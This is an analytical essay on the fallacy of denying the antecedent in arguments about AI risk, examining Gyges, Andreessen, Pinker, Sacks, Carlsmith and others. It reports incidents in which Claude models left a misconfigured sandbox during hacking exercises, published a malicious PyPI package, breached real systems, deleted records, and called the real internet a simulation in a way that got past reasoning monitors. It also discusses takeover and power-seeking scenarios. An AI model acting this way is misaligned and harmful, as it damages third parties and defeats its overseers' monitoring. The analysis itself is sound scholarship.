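# Denying the antecedent in arguments about AI capabilities, risk and safety

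## What denying the antecedent is and how to recognise it

Denying the antecedent is the deductive error of reasoning from "if A, then C" and "A is false" to "C is false". A is called the antecedent and C the consequent. The conclusion does not follow, because C may be true for some other reason. When writers on artificial intelligence make this error, they tend to name something that would make AI dangerous, point out that today's systems lack it, and conclude that there is no danger.

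SE Gyges (2026) wrote *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, a newsletter post from late November, to calm readers who feared they were living through a *Terminator* film. Gyges writes that if someone invents an AI that can get its own electricity, parts and guarded warehouse, then readers should be "a little worried" about it going rogue. Gyges then adds, "We're nowhere close to that. It's fine."

The logical problem lies only in the step from "nowhere close" to "fine", and those sentences are a small part of the post. Gyges also argues that people can unplug any present AI, that companies have supervised their systems more closely since a big incident in July 2026, and that AI mostly does what people tell it. But Gyges still calls AI companies "reasonably dangerous", because of government surveillance, their concentrated wealth and their talk of an arms race with China. *Against Doom & Pause AI*, also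 by Gyges, describes AI as dangerous in roughly the way physics or biology is, perhaps more so.

### The form of the error

Written out, the pattern is:

- If A, then C.
- Not A.
- Therefore, not C.

In Gyges's passage, A is "an AI can supply its own power, parts and premises" and C is "there is reason to worry about rogue AI".

Rain and wet ground give an everyday counterexample. If it has rained, the ground is wet. But if it has not rained, the ground may still be wet because a neighbour has left the sprinkler on. *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents* (Godden and Zenker, 2015) quotes a passage in which Aristotle uses rain and wet ground to illustrate the twin error, inferring rain from the wet ground. The same "if" sentence yields four arguments, two good and two bad.

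| Form | Added premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | It has rained | The ground is wet | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The ground is not wet | It has not rained | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | It has not rained | The ground is not wet | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The ground is wet | It has rained | No |

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Godden and Walton (2004), in *Denying the Antecedent as a Legitimate Argumentative Strategy*, use a truth table to test whether denying the antecedent is valid. On the standard reading in logic, "if A, then C" rules out only the situation where A is true and C is false. A and C could still both be true, both be false, or A could be false and C true. Adding "not A" rules out the situation where both are true. C is false in one of the remaining two situations and true in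 the other, so the premises don't settle whether C is true.

A sufficient condition guarantees a result, and a necessary condition is one without which the result cannot occur. Being an orchid is sufficient for being a plant but not necessary, since oaks are plants too. "If A, then C" means that A is sufficient for C, but A may or may not be necessary.

The argument becomes valid if we add a necessity premise, "C only if A", which means that without A there is no C. Together with "not A", this premise entails "not C". Sometimes people leave the necessity premise unstated because it is obvious. In Godden and Walton's example, "if Alfred is Betty's father, Betty is Alfred's daughter", the two halves describe the same relationship, so they are either both true or both false. Most conditionals about AI don't link their two halves this way. Adding an "only if" premise still makes the argument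 valid, but the disagreement then shifts to whether that premise is true.

Gyges offers some support for such a premise, noting just before the warehouse passage that AI needs electricity, hardware and maintenance from people around the clock. A sympathetic reader could take the argument to be that an AI can go rogue only if it can keep itself running without people, that no AI can do this, and that therefore no AI can go rogue. This argument is valid, but whether its premise is true depends on what "rogue" means. If it means outlasting a determined human effort to switch the system off, the premise is at least plausible. If it means doing serious damage that the system's owners never wanted, the post itself contains counterexamples, in which AI agents hacked into the wrong targets while running on electricity that people supplied. Gyges prefers to describe these as systems that somebody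 forgot to turn off or failed to watch. That may well be the right description, but the reader Gyges imagines addressing, who has just bought ammunition in case the power grid fails, still wants to know about the damage.

The premise has critics even in the narrower sense. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar argument by Blake Richards and co-writers, who hold that a superintelligence could take over only in a fully automated economy, since until then it would need people for energy and chips. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a system far better than humans at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets or manipulate the public. Their answer concerns a hypothetical machine and is no evidence about present ones, but it exposes a gap in the premise, because a system may depend on people for energy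 without being under their control.

### A case where the necessity premise is explicit

Most writers leave the "only if" unstated. Swoboda and colleagues make it explicit in their reconstruction of one popular argument, the Argument from Human Frailty. The first premise is that human frailty is a necessary condition of AI posing existential risk, by which they chiefly mean the risk of human extinction. "Frailty" covers limits of the people who design, use and regulate technology, such as poor foresight, carelessness, bias and malice. The next step is that people can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties, which they have good reason to do anyway. The conclusion is that there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

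The conclusion of this argument is about where to spend money and effort, and nobody making it claims that frailty is already absent or that AI poses no danger. But the reasoning rests on the same kind of premise that Gyges's passage needs, namely that the harm cannot happen without the named condition.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that premise. They imagine researchers in separate places, each acting sensibly, whose results become dangerous only in combination. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate, or combining results without thinking about the risks, is itself a human frailty. They concede that this reply has some merit, but a defender who traces decisions back far enough will end up counting every technological harm as human frailty. The premise is then trivially true and gives no guidance on what to do. To make it useful, the defender would need to find out which frailties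 matter most, and that may require studying takeover scenarios, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary. A writer can protect almost any necessity premise by stretching the named condition until it covers every case, but the premise becomes less informative as the condition widens.

### Why "if" sounds like "only if"

Denying the antecedent is understandably tempting because people tend to hear "if" as "if and only if". The linguists Geis and Zwicky named this tendency "conditional perfection" in 1971. Their example was "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." A child who hears this will assume that the speaker won't pay if the lawn isn't mowed, although the speaker hasn't said so.

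In *Pragmatic Considerations in the Interpretation of Denying the Antecedent*, Moldovan (2009) defends an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners expect a cooperative speaker to be as informative as the occasion requires. If washing the car had also been worth five dollars, the parent would have mentioned it. The parent mentioned only the lawn, so the child concludes that mowing is the only way to get the money. The parent's remark suggests this conclusion without literally stating it.

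Moldovan also explains when the suggestion does not arise. A notice on a bus may reserve a seat for passengers who are disabled or older than 70. Either condition is enough, so neither is necessary. A rulebook may list the grounds for a penalty across many pages, and a reader who finds one should not infer that it is the only one before reading the rest. Discussion of AI risk looks more like the rulebook than the lawn example, because different authors describe different ways things could go wrong, and someone who mentions one seldom claims to be listing them all.

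Psychologists have measured how often people draw the inference. In a typical experiment, a subject reads a rule such as "if a bird is a raven, then it is black", learns that Tweety is not a raven, and says whether it follows that Tweety is not black. Oaksford, Chater and Larkin (2000) analysed seven earlier studies in *Probabilities and Polarity Biases in Conditional Inference*. On average, about 60% of subjects accepted the inference when its conclusion was negative ("not black") and about 39% when the wording of the rule made the conclusion affirmative. The paper's opening pages quote higher averages, about 70% and 46%, from the same line of research.

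They then ran an experiment in which 30 undergraduates rated inferences about a faulty card-printing machine from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". Modus ponens averaged 6.41 and denying the antecedent 4.13. Ratings for the fallacy were higher when the numbers supplied made its conclusion probable (4.47) than when they made it improbable (3.78). This fits the researchers' view that people in these tasks estimate probabilities rather than apply logic, and some philosophers defend the inference itself on similar grounds. None of the material concerned AI, but the result suggests that a reader who already thinks AI is harmless may find a bad argument for its harmlessness easier to accept.

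### Whether to read such arguments charitably

If speakers so often mean "only if" when they say "if", perhaps critics should stop accusing them of a fallacy. Burke (1994) made the best-known case for this in *Denying the Antecedent*. His main example is "If capital punishment deterred murder, it would be justified. Since it doesn't, it isn't." Burke takes the first sentence as a preface, in which the speaker tells the audience that deterrence is the only thing at issue. The argument itself is that capital punishment does not deter murder and so is not justified, with an unstated premise that if it does not deter, it is not justified. The argument is valid on this reading.

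Burke claimed to need only a weak rule of interpretation, which he called the principle of fairness. Under this rule, we should not prefer a reading that contains a fallacy unless the balance of evidence favours it. He searched 81 books, along with many articles on fallacies, and found nine real passages offered as instances of denying the antecedent. He thought none of them justified the charge. He also argued that the passage sounds unnatural if we add "and" before "since it doesn't" to make it clear that the two sentences work together as premises. Burke took this as a sign that real arguers do not intend the "if" sentence as a premise.

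Godden and Walton object that the speaker asserted the "if" sentence, which is a very good reason to count it as part of the argument. Usually, the only reason to include the unstated premise is the interpreter's goodwill. Godden and Zenker report related, earlier complaints by Jonathan Adler: interpreters produce these rescues only after somebody has alleged a fallacy, a rescue is accurate only if it matches what the arguer was thinking, and adding a premise that nobody has supported doesn't improve an argument.

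Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2016), in *Denying the Antecedent*, criticise Burke's sample. They argue that textbook authors pick passages whose grammar mirrors the fallacy, which are the passages where a writer would most easily have noticed the mistake. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald give a published example from Bertrand Russell, who was answering the claim that people who do not believe in God will not behave well. Russell replied in part that Henry VIII believed and behaved badly. But a believer who behaves badly is not a counterexample to a claim about unbelievers. Henry VIII counts against the claim only for someone who has already inferred from it that believers behave well, and that inference denies the antecedent.

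The critics seem right that Burke's evidence cannot show the fallacy to be rare. But the dispute matters less than one might expect when weighing an argument about AI. Godden and Zenker cite Stone's 2012 point that any evidence showing the original inference to be bad also makes the charitable extra premise unacceptable. For example, an AI agent that does damage while running on its owner's electricity counts equally against both readings of Gyges. It is still better to try the charitable reading first, because it states the claim that needs defending.

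### What the denial can legitimately show

Godden and Walton agree that denying a merely sufficient condition for C does not establish "not C". But they defend denying the antecedent as a reply to someone else's argument. Suppose a proponent argues that A is true and that if A then C, and concludes C. A respondent who accepts the conditional but denies A commits no fallacy by concluding only that the proponent has not established C. The burden of proof then returns to the proponent, who must defend A, find another reason for C, or withdraw the claim.

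The two uses differ in what the "not" applies to. "You have not shown that C" is a judgement about the argument someone has made, and it no longer applies once someone gives a better one. "C is false" is a claim about the world and needs its own evidence.

Gyges was answering frightened people, so "we're nowhere close to that" can be read as a reply to their argument. It is a proper reply to someone who argues that AI will soon run its own power supply and that we should therefore fear it going rogue, because it removes that person's reason for fear. "It's fine" is a stronger claim and would have to rest on the other considerations in the post, such as the off switch and human supervision.

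The argument from fallacy is a special case of the same overreach. Someone finds a flaw in an argument for danger and concludes that there is no danger. This reasoning relies on a true conditional, that if the argument is sound, the danger is real. The critic denies the antecedent by showing that the argument is unsound, and then denies the consequent. But a sound argument is sufficient but not necessary for the truth of its conclusion, and people often argue badly for true conclusions. Godden and Walton's general rule for rebuttals is that showing a problem with an argument does not necessarily show a problem with its conclusion. The rule also applies to criticism of Gyges, since finding a gap between "nowhere close" and "fine" does not show that rogue AI is a threat.

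### A short test

A reader who suspects an argument of this kind, whether it is meant to reassure or to alarm, can take it through four steps.

1. Write down the condition and the result in the author's own terms, and check that the result means the same thing in the "if" sentence as in the conclusion. "Going rogue" and "doing damage" are not the same result.
2. Replace "if" with "only if" and ask whether the author says, or plainly relies on, the new sentence. If so, the argument is valid and the new sentence is what needs evidence.
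3. Look for a case, actual or realistic, in which the condition is absent and the result happens anyway. One such case refutes the "only if". If the author answers by widening the condition to take the case in, ask what the condition now excludes.
4. Where the "only if" fails, see whether a more modest conclusion would satisfy the author, namely that one particular reason for expecting the result has gone.

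## Arguments from missing goals, self-improvement or understanding

Gyges wrote only a few sentences about the missing power supply. Other writers have based more of their argument on something they think AI lacks, such as goals, the ability to improve itself, or real understanding of the world.

### Goals

In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 7,000-word manifesto against what he regarded as hysteria. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, quoted its claim that AI "doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". Andreessen added that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

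1. AI is not alive and never will be.
2. Only living things have goals.
3. So AI has no goals, and in particular does not want to kill anyone.
4. AI will kill people only if it wants to.
5. So AI will not kill people.

Andreessen states 1 and 3, and the word "because" commits him to 2. He doesn't write 4, the necessity premise, but the passage needs it to reassure readers who fear that AI will kill people. He compares AI to a toaster, but toasters start fires without wanting anything. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give a more serious example in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, although they think extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely. They warn that unexpected behaviour by an AI built into an autonomous nuclear strike system could have drastic consequences, and that a flawed, not very intelligent system is more likely to be the cause.

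Whether only living things have goals depends on what counts as a goal. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems. All four began as hacking exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude was told in the prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

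In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get one, so it tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a security vendor's database.

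A system shows goal-directed agency when it tries one means after another until something works, because it is choosing actions that lead to an outcome. Mythos 5 showed this kind of agency, which does not require being alive.

Andreessen's defenders can answer that people set the goal. Anthropic's findings support them, since it found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment. If "goals" means wants of a system's own, Andreessen may be right that Claude has none. But these models did harm while pursuing somebody else's goals, so it is false that AI does harm only if it has goals in that sense. If "goals" instead means goal-directed agency, it is false that AI has none. The argument seems to work only if "goals" changes meaning between the premises.

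The models' openness didn't make them easy to catch, either. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In July Anthropic had largely taken such reasoning at face value, but it changed its view after re-running the incident from various points with altered evidence. In those reruns, clearer signs that the targets were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

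Still, a sceptic can fairly reply that this falls far short of catastrophe. The models attacked because somebody had asked them to attack something, they ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, and each worked alone. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called a similar breakout by an OpenAI agent "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and his *When AI doesn't know the target is real* draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. That lesson is convenient for Sophos, which sells security, but Anthropic also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet.

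The rate of such conduct depends on which situations are counted. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but most of those transcripts probably never put a model in a comparable position. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, with internet access deliberately switched on. When Anthropic rebuilt its own worst incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

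So the incidents refute the claim that AI can't do harm without goals of its own, but not the claim that it can't cause extinction without them. Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, holds a view close to the second claim. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he called it "nonsense" that AI systems will come alive and wipe out humanity, and in the same answer urged the public to deal with the near-term risks.

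Some of the most alarmed writers also rely on the claim that AI will have goals. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Two steps in the argument are that such AI is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Showing that superintelligent systems will lack goals would defeat the argument. The fact that present systems are not alive doesn't show this, and the conduct of Mythos 5 is some evidence against it.

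### Pinker and the will to power

The psychologist Steven Pinker's argument differs in form from Andreessen's. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that ends with a superintelligent AI exterminating humanity with biological weapons in 2030. One of its co-authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarks that 2027, which the co-authors had thought the single most likely year, was then about six weeks away, though he grants that their median dates were later.

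A person can doubt a forecast of extinction without inferring safety from a missing condition. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict in the novelist's voice, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls *most* of the doomers' scenarios "preposterous", which leaves open that some are not. On this evidence, Pinker does not deny the antecedent.

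Pinker has long disputed the conditional that if a system is intelligent, it will seek power. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Natural selection gave some primates a taste for domination, but intelligence itself does not require one. This is a legitimate reply to any argument for AI danger that relies on that conditional.

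The usual answer is that a system can seek power without lusting for it, because money, access and freedom from interference help with almost any task. In a small example, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency only to rent a phone number.

Another of Pinker's older claims has held up less well. In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints, he writes that a system which pursued one goal while oblivious to every other would be "artificially stupid", and unlike anything an advanced society would invent and put in charge. One of the faults Anthropic found in these models is "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. An advanced society has therefore invented systems that sometimes behave this way, though none of these models was in charge of much, so Pinker may still be right that such a society wouldn't put them in charge.

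### Self-improvement

In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, posted a long statement on X. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* gives the full text, which begins, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Those narratives, Sacks writes, assumed a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals in the dust and quickly reach "godlike superintelligence". Instead the best models scored about the same on benchmarks and companies kept overtaking one another. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

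1. If the doomer narrative is right, the leading model rapidly improves itself and leaves the others behind.
2. No model has done so.
3. So the doomer narrative is wrong.

This is modus tollens, so it is valid. Sacks also states the condition he relies on when he says the narrative was "predicated on" take-off. The weak point is timing, because the first premise must include a date by which take-off should have happened. Events up to August 2025 cannot refute someone who expected take-off in 2030. *AI 2027*, for instance, had come out only four months earlier and set its main events in later years.

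A reader may want to go further and conclude that AI will bring no catastrophe. That argument needs a different conditional, that if AI takes off rapidly, the result will be catastrophic. Inferring that there will be no catastrophe because there has been no take-off denies the antecedent. Sacks leans towards this conclusion when he says that the progress he sees is not "the stuff of apocalyptic pronouncements" and that "Oppenheimer has left the building", but he doesn't quite draw it. The dystopia he finds most likely is an alliance of corporate and state power that uses AI for censorship and control, which doesn't require a self-improving machine.

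Sacks also has a separate argument, which does not depend on the absence of take-off in the same way. Five large American companies were competing at the frontier, and he expected rivalry between many systems to produce a balance of power instead of a single dominant system. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* treats this as the main message of the post. Such competition is positive evidence against one kind of disaster, and Sacks rightly hedges the argument: the race is "highly dynamic so this could change", and he offers "no guarantee" that competition will last. But competition is not evidence against harms that a single company's system can cause without dominating anybody. For example, Mythos 5 got into the security vendor's database despite competition between laboratories.

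Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, had agreed two years earlier that the same condition was missing but rejected the conclusion. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he wrote that he did not see rapid, radical self-improvement as "an immediate possibility". He was still deeply worried about what he called mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that have more and more access to the world. "The critical variable is not intelligence but power," he wrote, and a single idiot with the nuclear codes would need very little intelligence to do terrible damage. Marcus said he had no estimate of how likely any of this was, so his examples, which range from phishing to terrorism, don't establish how dangerous AI is, but they show how someone can agree with Sacks about take-off and still see serious risk.

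### How the premise about self-improvement has aged

By late 2026 it was harder to deny that AI was helping to improve AI. The main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal performance data, compute data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

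*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the limits of these numbers. The new pace is between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much on trust, especially the 80% figure.

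If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out step by step. Capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training and on how efficiently the training methods use it. If growth in computing power has not sped up, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Finding more efficient methods in turn takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of labour:

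speed-up in efficiency = √(speed-up in labour)

A two- to threefold speed-up in efficiency then requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The two figures are strikingly close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and changing the weight given to labour in the model would change its estimate.

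None of this yet amounts to recursive self-improvement, in which each better system speeds up the next improvement. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but admits that the extrapolation is naive.

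Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that fast progress on benchmarks does not show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need. Companies now train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check automatically, which works very well for code and mathematics, and benchmarks measure the same kind of task. He cites an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from human scientists' unpublished papers and had to design and carry out their own studies, which the scientists then graded. The agents could build the experimental setup, but they ignored feedback and didn't start over when an approach had plainly failed. Salvaggio also describes the METR study as "commissioned by Anthropic" and notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public. METR calls the study independent in its title, but says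 that Anthropic had the right to make redactions.

Salvaggio's objection works well against anyone who expects a closed loop with no people in it. It is weaker against METR's finding, because it relies on its own necessity premise, that AI can speed up AI research only if it can handle the open-ended parts. People can choose the questions and notice the dead ends while AI does the checkable work, and this division of labour could produce much of the acceleration that METR reports. Sacks's point about competition may also still hold, because METR measured how fast one company was moving, which is weak evidence of how far ahead of its rivals it was.

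Readers alarmed by the same evidence can also conclude too much, since faster research does not guarantee disaster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

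### Understanding

The Ayn Rand of Robbins's satire also supplies a compact version of the argument that AI doesn't really understand anything. Robbins is writing in character, so the view may not be hers, but plenty of people hold something like it:

1. A mind forms concepts from what it perceives.
2. This machine perceives nothing, so it cannot form concepts.
3. So it is good only for pattern recognition, complex calculation and second-hand prose.

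The unstated necessity premise is that a system can do original intellectual work only if it forms concepts. With that premise added, the argument is valid and implies that AI will not, for example, settle a question that mathematicians have failed to answer for decades.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By October, another internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Alexander (2026) notes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

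"AI lacks understanding" and "original mathematics requires understanding" together entail that AI cannot do original mathematics. Results like these show that it can, so at least one of the premises is false, but they don't show which. Perhaps proving theorems takes less understanding than people assumed, as playing chess did. Or perhaps the model does understand the mathematics, in whatever sense mathematicians do. Neither logic alone nor more theorems would settle which explanation is right. That would require a test of understanding that is separate from success at the task.

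Calling the disproof mere "complex calculation" would save the argument only by broadening the term's meaning, much as a defender of the Argument from Human Frailty can broaden the meaning of "frailty".

Predictions of this sort have been wrong before about much simpler tasks. Alexander recalls a 2022 debate in which Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not correctly answer how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander expected larger models to get it right and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker observed that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". These failures were evidence about the models of the day, but predicting that later models would also fail required some reason to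 think that the task needed something those models lacked and that larger models could not acquire it.

Alexander then argues too quickly in the other direction. He writes that we have "no compelling argument" for thinking that progress will level off at any particular point, such as just below human ability, and he expects AI to become more intelligent than people. But the lack of a good argument for a ceiling below human level doesn't show that there is no such ceiling. His case rests mostly on the record of steady improvement, which is very strong in mathematics. The record is weaker for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, and there the failed research agents that Salvaggio describes are still evidence of a real gap.

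Even where AI does lack understanding, it may still be dangerous. In another incident that Anthropic assessed, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed without checking that the exercise covered it, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a better understanding of its situation would probably have made it safer.

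## Conjunctive and disjunctive models of AI risk

A missing condition rules out a harm only if every route to that harm requires it. Writing down how the conditions combine helps to check this for a whole body of argument about AI. In a conjunctive risk model, harm occurs only if every listed condition holds, while in a disjunctive model any one of several routes is enough.

Suppose some harm requires three independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding. The chance that all three hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If one of them is absent, the chance falls to zero. Arguing from a missing condition to safety is valid in this model because the model assumes that each condition is necessary for the harm.

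Now suppose there are three independent routes to the harm, each with a 10% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one is 27.1%. Ruling out one route lowers that chance to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, which is useful but leaves most of the risk in place.

Real arguments usually combine conjunctive and disjunctive structures, as in "(A and B) or C". Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance, C has a 10% chance, and all three are independent. The first route, A and B, then has a 25% chance, and the total is 1 − 0.75 × 0.9, or 32.5%. Denying A rules out the first route regardless of B, but leaves the 10% chance from C.

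The forum reference entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models as simplifications. It gives Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk as an example of a conjunctive model and Nate Soares's as a disjunctive one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines such a catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking; that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and that understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

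| By 2070 | Estimate, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
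| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the column gives about 5%. In a note from May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not give new figures for each premise. He asks readers not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

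A conjunctive estimate is proportional to each of its factors. Someone who thinks the events of 2026 have settled the first premise can put 100% in the top row, which raises the original total from 5.1% to 7.9% if nothing else changes. Someone who is sure that AI will never pursue objectives can put zero there, which makes the total zero. But the premise concerns what people can build by 2070, so the fact that present systems lack some property isn't enough to justify the zero.

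But even a justified probability of zero applies only to the scenario in the table. Carlsmith leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people or causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power. Denying the first premise doesn't change the chance of either. He also says his figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, a system might seek power without having all three properties, or somebody might build a dangerous one out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

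Carlsmith writes that if he learned that one or more of the premises were false, he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century. That is a reasonable response to an unmet condition, and it is weaker than concluding "it's fine".

### Routes that the six premises leave out

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is more than 90% likely within our lifetimes. He thinks survival depends on a long chain of unlikely events, and he objects to readers who think his prediction of ruin does. In his view, people must solve the technical problem of giving AI the right goals, run the projects well and coordinate across the world to survive. If survival requires all of these, failing at any one is enough for ruin.

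Soares's model is less disjunctive than it sounds, though. It assumes that there is a problem of misaligned goals to solve, so its form is closer to "A and (B or C or D)", where A is the claim that this problem exists and B, C and D are different ways of failing to solve it. A sceptic makes little progress by ruling out one of these failures, but would rule out all of them by showing that A is false. Soares's estimate does not include misuse by humans.

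Kaj Sotala describes routes that differ in more basic ways. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) summarises his book chapter on the subject. In the usual story, he writes, an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its makers and takes over the world. Critics rightly object that this story depends on many specific details, and Sotala replies by listing alternatives to each of them.

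An AI might become dangerous through an "intelligence explosion", in which it rapidly improves itself, or it might have a single dangerous skill, such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. It might escape, or its owners might release it to keep up with competitors or because they trust it. It could even stay officially confined while a company follows all of its advice because nobody dares to overrule it. Sotala also includes catastrophes short of world takeover, since an AI that cannot take over the world may still be able to kill ten million people. An AI that fears being beaten by a rival AI also has a reason to attempt a takeover early, even with poor odds.

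In this scheme, the rapid take-off whose absence Sacks celebrated is one entry under one heading. Removing it rules out the classic takeover story but leaves others, such as the one in which companies and governments gradually hand their decisions to AI because it is profitable. The headings, however, combine conjunctively, because an AI needs both a source of dangerous ability and a way to use it. A sceptic who could rule out every entry under either heading would therefore have an answer to all of Sotala's scenarios. Sotala's list is good evidence that catastrophe does not require a rapid take-off, but because he attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, it provides no evidence of how likely catastrophe is.

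Andreessen's claim that AI doesn't want to kill anybody has a similar problem. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every possible case in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans into five categories. In the first, nobody intends to kill. In the other four, a state, another institution, an individual or an AI does, respectively. Only the last category requires an AI that wants to kill.

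For the category with no intention to kill, Critch and Tsimerman imagine robots gradually taking over the economy and then politics. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve. In their example of killing by states, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate when an enemy crosses certain lines, and a small violation sets off a chain of automatic attacks that no leader can stop. They wrote these stories to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. The five categories cover every case by definition, but a category on the list may still have almost no chance of happening.

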